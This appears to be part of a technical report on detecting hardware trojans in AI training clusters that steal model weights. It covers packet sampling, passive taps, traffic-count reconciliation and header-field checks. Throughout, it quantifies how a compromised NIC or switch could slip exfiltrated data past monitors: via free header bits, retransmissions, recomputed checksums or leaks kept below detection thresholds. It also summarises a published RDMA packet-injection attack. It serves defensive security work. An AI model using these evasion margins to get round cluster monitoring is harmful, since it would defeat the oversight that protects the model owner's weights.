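These logs take few resources to collect and are best at revealing traffic between machines that have no reason to communicate. A training job's layout largely fixes which GPUs exchange data, so an unfamiliar pair of addresses deserves investigation. But extra packets between two machines that already exchange terabytes would only slightly raise the traffic total in an existing record. In an MRC cluster, someone must also add up the records from every plane.

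Switches can also export sampled packet headers, usually through a system called sFlow. Arista's *sFlow* manual gives a default rate of one packet in 1,048,576 and a normal maximum of one in 16,384. To set a higher rate, an operator must add the keyword "dangerous" to the command. On most models the switch's CPU processes every sample and may drop some when it is busy, though some models have dedicated chips for this. The feature is off by default.

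According to Juniper's *sFlow monitoring technology*, sFlow exports the first 128 bytes of each sampled packet, which is enough to include the Ethernet, IP, UDP and RDMA headers. It also reports each port's traffic counters, every two seconds by default on Arista switches. An 800 Gb/s link can carry 200 GB in that time, more than the 140 GB model.

If the switch itself is suspect, its samples are much weaker evidence, and records from the next device along the path are better. Arista samples incoming packets by default, and on one family of routers Nokia supports outgoing samples only in a particular configuration. Incoming samples show packets before the switch changes them and can't include packets the switch created. On nearly all Arista models, software works out which port a sampled packet should have left through, so the record would look correct even if the chip had sent the packet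 elsewhere.

### What one packet in N can reveal

If a switch samples one packet in N at random, the chance that it misses all of k extra packets is (1 − 1/N)^k. The table gives this probability for N = 10,000, which is slightly more frequent sampling than Arista normally allows, and for Arista's two standard rates.

| Sampling rate | 1,000 packets all missed | 30,000 packets all missed | Packets needed for a 95% chance of at least one sample |
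|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 5.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 16,384 | 94.1% | 16.0% | 49,000 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 3.14 million |

A thousand packets hold about 4 MB, which is plenty for passwords and encryption keys but a tiny part of a model. The 1 Gb/s leak sends roughly 30,000 packets a second, so a switch that samples one packet in 10,000 would almost certainly sample the leak within a few seconds. At Arista's default rate, the switch would need 103 seconds to have a 95% chance of sampling it, and by then the trojan would have sent 12.9 of its 17.5 GB.

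If the 1,000 packets cross three switches that sample independently, instead of one, the chance that they all miss every packet falls from 90.5% to 74%.

But a sampled packet is useful only if someone can recognise it as unexpected. If they do so with probability q, the chance of recognising none of k packets sampled at a rate of one in N is (1 − q/N)^k. For 30,000 packets sampled at one in 10,000, lowering q from 100% to 1% raises that chance from 5% to 97%.

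The trojan's packets would be hard to recognize because they would make up a very small part of the sample. A full 800 Gb/s link carries about 24.4 million packets a second, so sampling one in 10,000 gives about 2,440 samples a second, of which about three would come from the trojan. Across 100,000 busy NICs, the collector would receive 244 million samples a second. A test that wrongly flagged only one packet in a billion would still raise a false alarm about every four seconds. For detecting the theft of a large model, a better way to distinguish the trojan's packets from legitimate ones would therefore help more than sampling more packets.

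Sampling is better at detecting altered headers. A trojan that changes a field in many packets also changes it in many samples, and a defender can examine the distribution of the field's values over time. Sampling can't reveal data hidden in packet timing, because at this rate the chance of sampling both packets in a neighbouring pair is one in 100 million, so the samples almost never record the gap between them.

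### Mirrored ports and full capture

A mirrored port gives a fuller record because the switch copies every packet from one port to another, where a separate machine stores it. Copying a busy port at full speed requires a second port of the same speed, so a defender can mirror only a few links at a time. The copies also wait in the switch's queues, which changes the time between them. Mirroring is good evidence about a NIC's packets and headers as long as the switch is trustworthy.

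Recording every packet on a large training fabric isn't realistic. An 800 Gb/s NIC sends up to 100 GB a second, so 100,000 NICs send up to 10 petabytes a second, counting each packet once, at its sender. At that rate, one minute of traffic would fill 600 petabytes. Keeping only the first 128 bytes of each packet cuts the rate to about 310 terabytes a second, or 3.1 GB a second for each NIC. Full capture is still reasonable for a few suspect NICs over seconds or minutes.

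Storing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, doesn't remove the need to store the data itself. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that an outside inspector keep only hashes of a data centre's traffic to check compliance with AI agreements. The operator would still have to store the original data in case the inspector asked for it.

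### Passive taps and random recording

A passive optical tap splits the light in a fibre and sends part of it to a recorder. The tap has no electronics that could contain a trojan, and the chips at either end of the fibre have no control over the copy. The tap also preserves the timing of packets, though the recorder needs an accurate clock to measure it.

The recorder has network chips of its own, so a defender should buy it from a different supplier than the equipment under test. To monitor an MRC NIC with eight planes, the defender has to tap eight links in both directions. In the Spectrum-X design, fibres from the NICs pass through passive optical boxes that distribute them among the planes, and these boxes could be a convenient place for the splitters. Optical splitters don't work on short copper cables.

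*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes taps inside the cluster as one of six layers of verification. The taps are meant to help one country check another's AI work, so the paper treats both the data centre's operator and its chips as untrusted. It considers taps on a GPU's memory or NVLink connections, which would capture the most data but be harder to build, because those links run at terabytes a second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the GPU. It also considers taps between servers, at around 100 GB a second, which are easier to build but would not capture data that stays inside a server.

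They suggest placing the second kind at NICs, InfiniBand connections or switches. The exact position is critical for a defender worried about trojans, because a tap built into a NIC would depend on that NIC, unlike one on the fibre beside it.

Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would keep only random samples. Trusted computers would then rerun parts of the work and check that the cluster ran only the code its operator had declared. The researchers call this check an unsolved problem. Looking for a trojan is a narrower task, because a defender who owns the cluster can compare the recorded packets with the requests in a SigmaTrace log and doesn't have to reconstruct the program.

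Random recording works best when it captures all traffic in short windows. Cankaya and colleagues give the probability that k random checks find at least one false record as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the fraction of records that are false. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the probability is 96%, regardless of total traffic.

The same formula applies to windows of traffic. A 10-millisecond window on a full 800 Gb/s link takes 1 GB. Recording 3,200 windows would take 3.2 TB and give a 96% chance of catching a trojan that is active in one window in a thousand, if someone can recognise its activity in the recording. For a trojan active in one window in a million, a 95% chance would require about three million windows, or 3 PB.

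Each window would capture about 305 packets from the 1 Gb/s leak, along with the ordinary packets around them and the gaps between them. This is much better evidence than three isolated headers a second. The windows must come at unpredictable times. Because the tap is passive, the NIC receives no signal that a recording has begun.

A defender can also choose links at random. Splitters are simple, but recorders that keep up with these links are expensive, so it makes sense to install many splitters and move a few recorders among them. How well random selection works depends on the number of infected chips. If the trojan is in the design of every NIC, a tap on any link where it is active is enough. If someone tampered with 300 cards out of 100,000, taps on a random 1% of the NICs would have a 4.9% chance of missing all 300. With only one bad card, the chance of missing it is 99%, and choosing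 links from the exposure map works better than choosing at random.

Encryption limits what all of these recordings can show. Baker and colleagues note that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key. The operator can keep each session's keys and decrypt the recording later, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for their own system.

### Why the boundary is not enough

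Capturing traffic at the cluster boundary takes much less storage than capturing it at the training NICs. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 Gb/s as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. Recording one such link at full load produces about 1.1 petabytes a day, an amount one training NIC can send in about three hours.

A recorder at the boundary, even one that stores every packet, can't capture a packet that a trojaned NIC sends to another server on the fabric, because that packet never reaches the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their design, which aims to stop results from leaving rather than to expose hidden work inside. They suggest internal taps as an additional defence.

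The boundary recorder cannot capture the stolen data until a second device sends it out, perhaps much later and in a different form. The recording would then show that device as the sender, not the NIC that copied the weights. A recording with no sign of theft could also mean that the data has not left yet. In multi-site training, the recorder also captures traffic between sites, but not within each one.

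In the table below, "yes" means the record would contain the evidence, though someone would still have to recognise it. The last column shows where a trojan would have to be for the record to come from the suspect chip itself.

| Instrument | Added packets | Altered headers | Shifted timing | Suspect writes its own record if the trojan is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host packet tools | No, RDMA bypasses them | No | No | Neither NIC nor switch |
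| NIC counters and telemetry | Only as a change in totals | No | Only large delays | **NIC or DPU** |
| Packet capture on the NIC | Yes, if the copy is complete | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Unreliable | **NIC or DPU** |
| Communication traces, including SigmaTrace | Expected volume only, for comparison | No | Request times only | Neither NIC nor switch |
| Switch counters and flow logs | Unfamiliar pairs of machines, changes in totals | No | Only large delays | **Switch** |
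| Sampled headers | A few, if recognisable | Yes, over many samples | No | **Switch** |
| Mirrored ports | Yes | Yes | Poorly | **Switch** |
| Passive tap, random windows | Yes, if active during a window | Yes, if active during a window | Yes, with precise timestamps | Neither NIC nor switch |
| Passive tap, full capture | Yes | Yes | Yes, with precise timestamps | Neither NIC nor switch |
| Passive tap at the boundary only | Only in traffic that leaves | Only in traffic that leaves | Only in traffic that leaves | Neither NIC nor switch |

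## Look for inserted packets by reconciling traffic counts

If a trojan adds packets to the training fabric, the fabric carries more traffic than the job needs. A defender can look for the surplus by calculating how much traffic each link should have carried, comparing that with the measured count, and trying to explain any difference.

### The procedure

1. List the job's collective operations and work out how many bytes and packets each NIC should send and receive. A log of software requests, such as SigmaTrace's, gives these totals directly. It also covers expert parallelism, where the amounts change from step to step.
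2. Count the traffic at the sender, at each switch and at the receiver over the same period. In an MRC cluster, add up all the planes.
3. Subtract the known overhead, such as headers, acknowledgements and retransmissions.
4. Investigate what remains.

For the 140 GB model sharded over 64 GPUs, each NIC sends 15.3 GB in each of the two all-gathers and another 15.3 GB in the reduce-scatter. That makes 45.9 GB per batch, or 11.2 million packets of 4,096 bytes.

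Reconciling the counts requires three comparisons, each of which tests a different chip. If more packets reach the first switch than the software requested, the sending NIC may be inserting the extra ones. If more packets leave a switch than enter it, that switch may be inserting them. If the last switch delivers packets that the receiving software never sees, the receiving NIC may be absorbing them.

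The counts have to cover exactly the same period. A full 800 Gb/s link carries 24,400 packets in a millisecond, so two counters read a millisecond apart can differ by that many packets when nothing is wrong. That error is 0.2% of one batch, more than the 0.125% of a link that the 1 Gb/s leak would use. The same error is negligible over an hour of traffic. Reading the counters between steps, when the links are quiet, also reduces it.

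### Why training traffic suits this test

The volume of traffic between machines is predictable in data-parallel training, unlike in an ordinary data centre, because the same GPUs exchange the same amount of data at every step. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "temporal symmetry", meaning that each link carries nearly the same volume at every step as long as the set of broken links stays the same. Volume is a better measure than speed here because GPUs that start late change the timing but not the total.

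Khashab and colleagues found that during a tightly synchronised collective operation, healthy NICs either send at full speed or wait. A defender can therefore check the idle periods separately, when only small control packets should appear. This works less well for jobs that communicate while they compute, as large training jobs try to do, because their NICs are seldom idle.

### Monitors that already compare expected and observed traffic

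FlowPulse looks for links that silently drop packets. The switch nearest the receiving GPU counts the bytes that arrive from each second-tier switch during one all-reduce in each training step. The communication library marks the packets of that all-reduce, and the network gives them priority so that other traffic doesn't affect how they spread across the second-tier switches.

FlowPulse can predict the volume in three ways. The simplest is a formula. If two GPUs exchange d bytes through s second-tier switches, and f of those switches have a failed link to either end, each remaining switch should carry d/(s − f) bytes. A simulation is more precise but has to run before every job. The system can also learn the volume from the first few training steps, which is risky because the baseline would include traffic from any trojan that was already active.

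The method raises an alarm when the volume differs from the prediction by more than 1%. In simulations with 32 first-tier and 16 second-tier switches, this threshold produced no errors when the faulty link dropped at least 1.5% of its packets. When other links had already failed, the drop rate had to be at least 2.5% for the same result.

*SpraySense* (Krebs, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a later system from much the same group, counts packets instead of bytes. The communication library sends the size of each transfer in a 17-byte message. The receiving switch calculates the expected number of packets on each path, λ = N/k for N packets spread over k paths. It reports a fault if the count on any path falls below λ − s√λ, where s sets the sensitivity.

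The number of missing packets grows in proportion to λ, while the random variation grows only with √λ, so longer measurements reveal smaller faults. On a testbed with eight second-tier switches, SpraySense made no errors once it had counted enough packets on each path:

| Share of packets dropped on the faulty link | Packets needed per path | Training steps needed with 64 second-tier switches |
|---|---|---|
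| 1.5% | 7,000 | 0.5 |
| 1.0% | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 60,000 | 4.4 |

The last column is an estimate for training Llama 3 70B, based on the testbed results.

SpraySense made this comparison on real switches during real collective operations, while the evidence for FlowPulse comes only from simulations. Both systems are designed to detect failures, not an adversary. SpraySense raises an alarm only when too few packets arrive. Both systems count only marked packets, so they would miss packets that a NIC sent outside the marked transfer. SpraySense's announcement also passes through the NIC, which could change it. SpraySense doesn't yet support networks that drop packets in normal operation, such as MRC networks.

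The thresholds are also too high. One percent of an 800 Gb/s link is 8 Gb/s, enough for a NIC to send its 17.5 GB share of the example model in 17.5 seconds.

A defender can detect inserted packets much better by adding up the packet counts from all the paths. Most of the variation these systems have to tolerate comes from how packets divide among paths, and it cancels out in the total. If a trojan added 0.125% to the example NIC's traffic, the total for one batch would be about 14,000 packets too high, however the switches had spread them.

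### Malicious devices and colluding neighbours

Security researchers have used traffic counts to find malicious routers for more than 25 years. The principle of conservation of flow is that a device must either absorb what it receives or send it on. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) examines WATCHERS, an early system of this kind, and points out that the principle works only under several assumptions about the protocol.

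*Fatih* (Mızrak, Cheng and colleagues, 2005) presents a system that compares traffic records from the two ends of a stretch of network. The paper defines packet fabrication as packets that the far end reports but the near end never sent. It describes plain packet counts as low-overhead but fragile, because a malicious router can drop a real packet and insert one of its own without changing the count. In a training fabric, the sender would then have to resend the dropped packet, so the swap should show up as an unexplained retransmission.

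Fatih can also detect a substitution directly by comparing fingerprints, which are short hashes of each packet's contents. The hash has to leave out or correct for anything that routers normally change. In an MRC network, this includes the destination address, which every switch shifts.

At four bytes per packet, fingerprints for a full 800 Gb/s link would take up about 98 MB a second at each measuring point. A 1% sample would reduce this to about 1 MB a second, but both ends must use the same secret rule to choose packets so that they fingerprint the same ones. Ordinary switch sampling doesn't allow this comparison, because each switch chooses packets independently.

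Collusion between routers makes the comparison harder. Mızrak and colleagues give an example with seven routers in a row, where the third, fourth and fifth are malicious. The fourth drops 80 of 100 packets, but the third and fifth report that all 100 passed. The loss then appears to be between the fifth and sixth routers, so the sixth comes under suspicion even though it is working correctly.

They solve this by assuming that at most k neighbouring routers are malicious and comparing traffic counts at the ends of every stretch of three to k + 2 routers. At least one of these stretches will have an honest router on each side of the malicious group. The comparison can identify a suspect stretch, but not which router in it is malicious.

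This solution works poorly against a trojaned NIC because *Fatih* assumes that the device where traffic enters or leaves the network reports that traffic accurately. If a NIC adds packets at the start of the path, every switch receives them and passes them on, so all the switch counts agree. If the receiving NIC has the same trojan and absorbs the packets, the two NICs' counts can agree as well. The extra packets show up only when the counts are compared with the software's own requests.

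Collusion among switches is also more plausible in a training cluster than on the internet. An MRC path has at most three switches, and they may all contain the same chip. In that case k is 3, and only the NICs at the two ends are left to compare. A passive tap beside each NIC would add an independent record.

*Fatih* also depends on knowing the path each packet takes, and packet spraying creates many paths. The requirements that *DFL* (Zhang et al., 2013) sets out for data-centre networks suit spraying better. Its method should withstand colluding routers that fabricate or delay packets, without requiring routers to know a packet's later path or store a record for each packet.

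### Ordinary reasons for a mismatch

Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026), in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, describe the extra packets that healthy MRC NICs send. A defender has to account for these and for the other ordinary causes of a mismatch:

| Cause | Effect on the counts | How to account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet headers | More bytes, same number of packets | Calculate from the packet format |
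| Acknowledgements, including reports of missing packets | More small packets in the opposite direction | Compare with the data packets received |
| Retransmissions | More full-size packets than the software requested | Match them to lost or trimmed packets |
| Probes and port-status messages | More small packets, even in quiet periods | Count each type separately and compare NICs |
| Trimmed packets, whose contents a congested switch has removed | Fewer bytes after the switch, same number of packets | Count packets that arrive without contents |
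| Link flaps, in which a link briefly fails and recovers | A burst of losses, then retransmissions | Compare with the switches' link logs |

Retransmissions need the most care because they are as large as ordinary data packets and contain model data. MRC marks each one with a bit in the header, but the sending NIC sets that bit, so the mark alone doesn't prove that a packet is a real retransmission. The defender should check that a similar number of packets went missing.

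Very few packets are lost in production. Araujo and colleagues recorded losses as a job on 75,000 GPUs started up without a list of broken links to avoid. Within a couple of minutes, the rate fell well below one lost packet per second per NIC, or one in 25 million at full speed. If a trojan replaced one lost packet per second with its own, it would leak about 4 kB/s. At that rate, a NIC would need 49 days to send 17.5 GB, so normal losses can hide only a very slow leak.

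Serious failures change this only slightly. When a second-tier switch stopped forwarding during a 75,000-GPU job, it dropped about 580,000 packets, or roughly eight per NIC on average. If one NIC sent thousands of extra retransmissions at that moment, the failure would be a poor explanation for them.

Link flaps are routine in large clusters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts the rate at one every 48 seconds in a cluster with ten million optical transceivers. In MRC clusters, a connection often loses only one packet when a link between two switches flaps, and operators leave such links in service.

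A flap on a NIC's own link causes many more losses, and the NIC can take a few seconds to move all its traffic to other links. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, one faulty transceiver made four of these links flap and cut the job's speed by about 25% for a minute. It makes sense to exclude such periods from the main calculation but keep the records, because a NIC that often needs this exception is worth investigating.

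Probes are far more common than losses. Monitoring software in OpenAI's clusters probes every link every millisecond, which adds at least 4,000 packets a second to the traffic of a NIC with four links. These probes are easy to subtract because the server software that sends them can also log them. MRC NICs may also send their own path probes, which a defender has to identify by type and size.

These figures apply only to MRC. Plain RoCEv2 networks usually make senders pause instead of dropping packets, so losses should be rarer. But when a packet is lost, the sender resends everything from that packet onward, so one loss can produce many retransmissions. A defender needs separate baselines for the two protocols.

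### What a small remainder could contain

Suppose a NIC sends 50 GB/s on average, and after all these corrections 0.001% of its traffic remains unexplained. That is 500 kB/s, or about 122 full-size packets a second. The table shows how long a NIC would need to send its 17.5 GB share of the example model within different amounts of unexplained traffic.

| Unexplained share | Data rate | Packets per second | Time to send 17.5 GB |
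|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 MB/s | 122,000 | 35 seconds |
| 0.1% | 50 MB/s | 12,200 | 6 minutes |
| 0.01% | 5 MB/s | 1,220 | 58 minutes |
| 0.001% | 500 kB/s | 122 | 9.7 hours |
| 0.0001% | 50 kB/s | 12 | 4 days |

If all eight NICs in a server leaked at 500 kB/s, they could send the whole 140 GB model to a receiver on the fabric in 9.7 hours. A remainder that looks like a rounding error can therefore matter over a training run that lasts weeks.

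A calculation error could explain 122 packets a second, although normal MRC losses could not. Headers add about 2% to the traffic, so an error of one part in 2,000 in the header estimate is enough to produce a remainder of 0.001%. The packet count is easier to get right because headers don't affect it.

How the remainder behaves can help explain it. If it rises and falls with the amount of training traffic, the header formula may be wrong. If it continues while the job is paused, it probably comes from probes or another program. If it comes in bursts after link flaps, retransmissions are the likely cause. A remainder that fits none of these patterns, or that appears on one vendor's NICs but not on another's running the same job, justifies moving a recorder to that link. At 122 packets a second, a 10-millisecond recording would contain only one or two of the packets, so the recorder would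 need to make many recordings.

### The theoretical limit on hidden packets

*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) derives how many packets an intruder can add to a stream before an observer notices, assuming Poisson traffic, in which packets arrive at random at an average rate λ. Over a time T, the intruder can add on the order of √(λT) packets, and the observer can do little better than guess whether any were added. If the number grows faster than that, the observer will detect the intrusion with high probability.

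The square root comes from random variation in the traffic. A Poisson stream has λT packets on average, with a standard deviation of √(λT), so an addition much smaller than √(λT) is hard to distinguish from normal variation. An observer can detect a larger addition by counting packets alone. An alarm at λT + √(λT/α) packets keeps the chance of a false alarm below α. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any stream in which the gaps between packets are independent and follow the same distribution, with a limit on the order of √N for a stream of N packets.

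If the NIC in the example sent Poisson traffic at 50 GB/s, it would send about 44 billion packets an hour, with a standard deviation of 210,000. The 0.001% leak would raise the hourly count by 2.1 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It would raise the daily count by more than ten standard deviations, because the leak grows in proportion to time while the random variation grows with the square root of time.

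The result depends on assumptions that don't hold for training traffic. Soltani and colleagues assume that the observer knows the statistical pattern of the gaps between packets, but doesn't know how many packets the sender meant to send and can't tell real packets from added ones. A defender with a log of software requests knows the intended number and can check individual packets against the log. In the 2016 paper's second scenario, the observer can verify packets, so the intruder can't insert any and has to alter the timing of real ones.

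The gaps aren't independent either. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) measured traffic on a testbed training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Even over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds, peak traffic was more than 60 times the average. The training software coordinated the bursts from different machines so that they didn't cause congestion.

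How much a trojan can hide therefore depends on how accurately the defender can predict the traffic, so √N is not a reliable limit for either side. If the prediction is exact, the trojan can hide only within the errors in the overhead calculation, which may be much smaller than √N. A rough prediction lets it hide far more, and counting for longer doesn't help. For example, if the expected total is uncertain by 0.1%, a trojan can add up to 0.1% to the traffic every hour for as long as the job runs.

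## Check packet headers for altered fields

Traffic counts can reveal extra packets, but not a message that a chip writes into the headers of packets the job needed anyway. To find such a message, a defender has to know what each header value should have been.

### A RoCEv2 packet, header by header

A RoCEv2 packet begins with three ordinary network headers. The Ethernet header gives the hardware addresses for the next link, the IP header gives the addresses of the two NICs, and the UDP header gives two port numbers. The destination port is always 4791, according to *RoCEv2 specification*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The source port can be any number, and switches in conventional networks use it to spread connections over different paths.

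The base transport header (BTH) comes next. It contains an operation code, the number of the destination queue pair and a 24-bit packet sequence number. A packet that writes to remote memory can also have an RDMA extended transport header (RETH), which contains the memory address, a key that permits access to that memory, and the length of the transfer. Safari Books Online's *RC Message Transfer Primer* shows that only the first packet of a long RoCEv2 write has this header.

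Two checksums come after the packet's contents. The invariant CRC (ICRC) stays with the packet from one NIC to the other, while Ethernet's frame check sequence covers a single link.

MRC keeps this structure but changes several parts:

| Part | RoCEv2 over IPv4 | MRC with SRv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 bytes | 14 bytes |
| Outer IPv6 header, with the route | None | 40 bytes |
| IP header | 20 bytes | 40 bytes |
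| UDP header | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| BTH | 12 bytes | 12 bytes, with new bits for retransmissions and timestamps |
| Timestamp header | None | Optional |
| RETH | 16 bytes, first packet of a write | Every data packet |
| ICRC and frame check | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |

MRC uses the same UDP port as RoCEv2 but different operation codes, so a monitoring tool written for RoCEv2 will accept MRC packets and parse them incorrectly. OpenAI and its partners published the MRC specification in May 2026, so a defender can write a correct parser.

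The longer headers may also be cut off in samples. If the RETH is still 16 bytes long, it ends 130 bytes into an MRC packet, but switches usually export only the first 128 bytes of each sampled packet. The sample then loses the end of the length field, and an optional timestamp header would push more of the RETH past the cutoff. Keeping 192 bytes per packet would avoid this in most cases, but would produce 4.7 GB of data a second instead of 3.1 GB for an 800 Gb/s NIC at full load.

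### Fixed, computable and free fields

A checker can sort every header field into one of three classes:

| Class | Examples | Reference | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | UDP destination port, MRC's operation-code prefix, unused bits | The protocol specification | Any other value is an error |
| Computable | Addresses, lengths, sequence numbers, memory keys, ICRC | Connection settings, earlier packets, the log of software requests | Recalculate and compare |
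| Free | Choice of path, timestamps, labels that match a probe to its reply | None | Statistics, or a device that overwrites the field |

A monitor can compute the expected values of most header fields. The sequence number should rise by one with each new packet, and a retransmission should repeat an earlier number. The memory address and length should match a request in a log such as SigmaTrace's. Every MRC data packet has a memory address, so the address and sequence number should advance together within a write, and a monitor can check each against the other. MRC also gives data, retransmissions and control packets different priority labels in the IP header, and the label should match the packet's type.

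The NIC can choose some header values only once per connection. For example, it chooses a queue pair's number when a connection opens, and every later packet has to repeat it. Training connections last a long time, so the NIC rarely chooses a new number, and a trojan could hide very little data this way.

Some RDMA packets have no free fields. *Sub-2 µs round trip between an FPGA and a decoding host* (Chin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a link for controlling a quantum computer in which the sender copies every header from a template and changes only 12 bytes. Those bytes hold the sequence number, the memory slot and the ICRC, all of which an observer can calculate. This works because the link carries one fixed type of message over a single cable. A training NIC can send packets over many paths, and the choice of path creates the largest free field in an MRC packet.

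### What the checksums cover

The receiving NIC recalculates the ICRC and rejects the packet if the result differs. Some fields have to change on the way, so the calculation leaves them out by replacing them with fixed values. The Linux kernel's *rxe icrc.c*, which implements the calculation in software, treats the fields as follows:

| | Left out of the ICRC | Covered by the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
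| IPv4 | Time to live, type of service, header checksum | Addresses and the other fields |
| IPv6 | Hop limit, traffic class, flow label | Addresses and the other fields |
| UDP | Checksum | Both ports, length |
| RDMA headers | One reserved byte in the BTH | Everything else |
| Contents | Nothing | Everything |

A switch lowers the time to live or hop limit by one and may mark the packet to signal congestion. The ICRC can't cover these fields because it would no longer match after the first switch. In MRC, it also can't cover the outer destination address, which every switch shifts.

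Header fields need a direct check whether or not the ICRC covers them. A receiver won't reject a packet when a field outside the ICRC changes. If a chip changes a covered field, it can calculate a new ICRC, because the ICRC is an ordinary 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC) with no secret key, designed to catch accidental damage.

A chip doesn't even need to process the whole packet again. If p is the original packet and Δ marks the bits that changed, then

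ICRC(p ⊕ Δ) = ICRC(p) ⊕ c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ …

where ⊕ means exclusive-or and there is one constant c for each changed bit. Each constant depends only on the bit's position in the packet. Chin and colleagues use this property to calculate the ICRC without storing any of the packet, and all their FPGA logic together adds only 12 nanoseconds to a round trip. The full calculation is also cheap. In *RoCE BALBOA* it runs at 100 Gb/s and uses less than 1% of the chip's logic.

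Some commercial hardware already appears to update the ICRC when it changes a header. In *DOCA Flow 'custom header' causes ICRC failure of RoCEv2 on BF3*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports changing the UDP source port of RoCEv2 packets on a BlueField-3 DPU. The ICRC stayed valid even though it covers that port, so the card must have updated it. When the user added a custom parser, the card filled the ICRC with ones. A valid ICRC is therefore not evidence that a header is unaltered, and a configuration problem may cause an invalid one.

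### Forged packets that look correct

A valid RDMA header does not prove that a packet came from the expected sender. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) showed that an ordinary user on a server could inject packets into another program's RDMA connection on the same NIC. None of the NICs tested stopped a user from opening a second connection to the same destination. The receiving NIC could not tell the two senders apart because RDMA packets name the destination queue pair but not the source.

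The sequence number gave little protection. The researchers sent packets with all 16.8 million possible values in 1.6 seconds. This returned the counter to its starting value, so the original connection could continue. Encrypting the link with IPsec didn't help, because both connections used the same keys on the same card.

The attack came from software on a working NIC. A trojan in the NIC could do this more easily because the NIC builds the headers itself. In both cases, the forged packet can pass every format check, so a checker has to compare it with what the software requested. A burst of 16.8 million packets would also be obvious in the traffic counts.

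Taranov and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), Broadcom and Intel. They proposed making NICs refuse duplicate connections, adding the source queue pair to packets, or giving RDMA a secure transport. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) notes that RDMA still has no built-in encryption or authentication, although some expensive NICs can encrypt traffic. The paper's prototype encrypts traffic in a switch, but only at up to 1.9 Gb/s, and doesn't address tampering. The header changes that Sohan and colleagues list for MRC include neither a source queue pair nor an authentication code.

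Newer research designs use secret keys, but their value against a trojan depends on which device holds the key, and no key can protect a field that the NIC is supposed to choose. *TNIC* (2025) describes a NIC that adds a 64-byte attestation to each RDMA message. This could expose a switch that changes the message, but a trojan in the NIC might be able to get its own messages attested. *LiHA* (2026) instead uses software on the server to add a keyed digest to each UDP packet before the NIC receives it. This protects better against a trojan in the NIC, but the software works on packets that pass through the operating system, which RDMA traffic bypasses.

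### How much choice MRC leaves the NIC

Each MRC packet contains a 32-bit entropy value that identifies the packet's path. The sender splits this value between the UDP source port and the IPv6 flow label. With SRv6, each value corresponds to one known route, and the NIC uses the value to fill in a template for the outer destination address.

A checker with the same template can calculate the address from the entropy value and compare it with the address in the packet. It should always do this, because the switches forward the packet by its address and would deliver it even if the two did not match.

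The number of available routes limits which values the NIC may use. In the eight-plane design that Araujo and colleagues describe, each first-tier switch has 256 links to the second tier, so there are at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 direct routes to a NIC in another group. Choosing one of them can encode at most 11 bits. A connection normally uses 128 to 256 of these routes, which lowers the limit to at most 8 bits.

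The table shows the most data a NIC could hide in this choice when sending at full speed, about 24.4 million packets a second. The last column uses the 17.5 GB share of weights from the earlier example.

| What the checker knows | Free bits per packet | Upper limit | Time for 17.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the packet format | 32 | 98 MB/s | 3 minutes |
| All routes in the network | 11 | 34 MB/s | 9 minutes |
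| The connection's 256 permitted routes | 8 | 24 MB/s | 12 minutes |
| The permitted routes and the order of their use | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Not practical |

Checking that packets use permitted routes is worthwhile, but it cuts the limit only to a quarter, so the order in which the NIC uses those routes matters more. The MRC specification leaves that order to each manufacturer. If a NIC rotates through its list in a fixed order, a checker can predict the next value and investigate any departure. If it chooses at random, the checker has no exact sequence to compare against. A buyer should ask the manufacturer for the spraying algorithm, including any random seed.

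In MRC, a controller (privileged software on the server) can supply an explicit list of paths or let the NIC generate one. An explicit list gives the checker a reference that didn't come from the suspect chip.

If the order of path choices isn't known, a monitor can only check them statistically. Sampling one packet in 10,000 from a fully loaded NIC gives about 8.8 million headers an hour. With 256 paths, that is about 34,300 headers per path, with a standard deviation of 185 if the choices are random. A path used 2% more often than expected would be 3.7 standard deviations above the expected count after an hour and 18 after a day.

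A frequency test is easy to run but weak. Encrypted data looks random, so a trojan hiding it could use all the paths equally often. Testing the order of the paths requires consecutive packets from a full capture of every plane. A 10-millisecond capture contains about 244,000 packets, which the checker has to separate by connection.

The checker can also test whether the NIC's path choices respond to events in the network. A NIC without a trojan temporarily avoids a path after a congestion mark and stops using it after a loss. The receiver reports both in its acknowledgements, so a tap beside the sender can record the event and the NIC's response. If the order of paths changes without either event, the NIC needs closer study. Comparing it with another vendor's NIC on the same job is less useful here, because the two may use different algorithms.

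### Timestamps and control packets

The other free fields in MRC are smaller, and an operator can avoid some of them. For example, a sender may put a timestamp in each packet to measure the round trip, but it can instead keep the time in its own memory, which removes the field from the packet. If the operator needs timestamps, a tap with an accurate clock can check them, but only down to the precision of its clock and the sender's, so the last few bits remain free.

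Control packets have a mixture of computable and free fields:

| Packet | What the checker can calculate | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Which packets arrived, how many bytes, which had congestion marks | The NIC's reports of its own delay and memory pressure |
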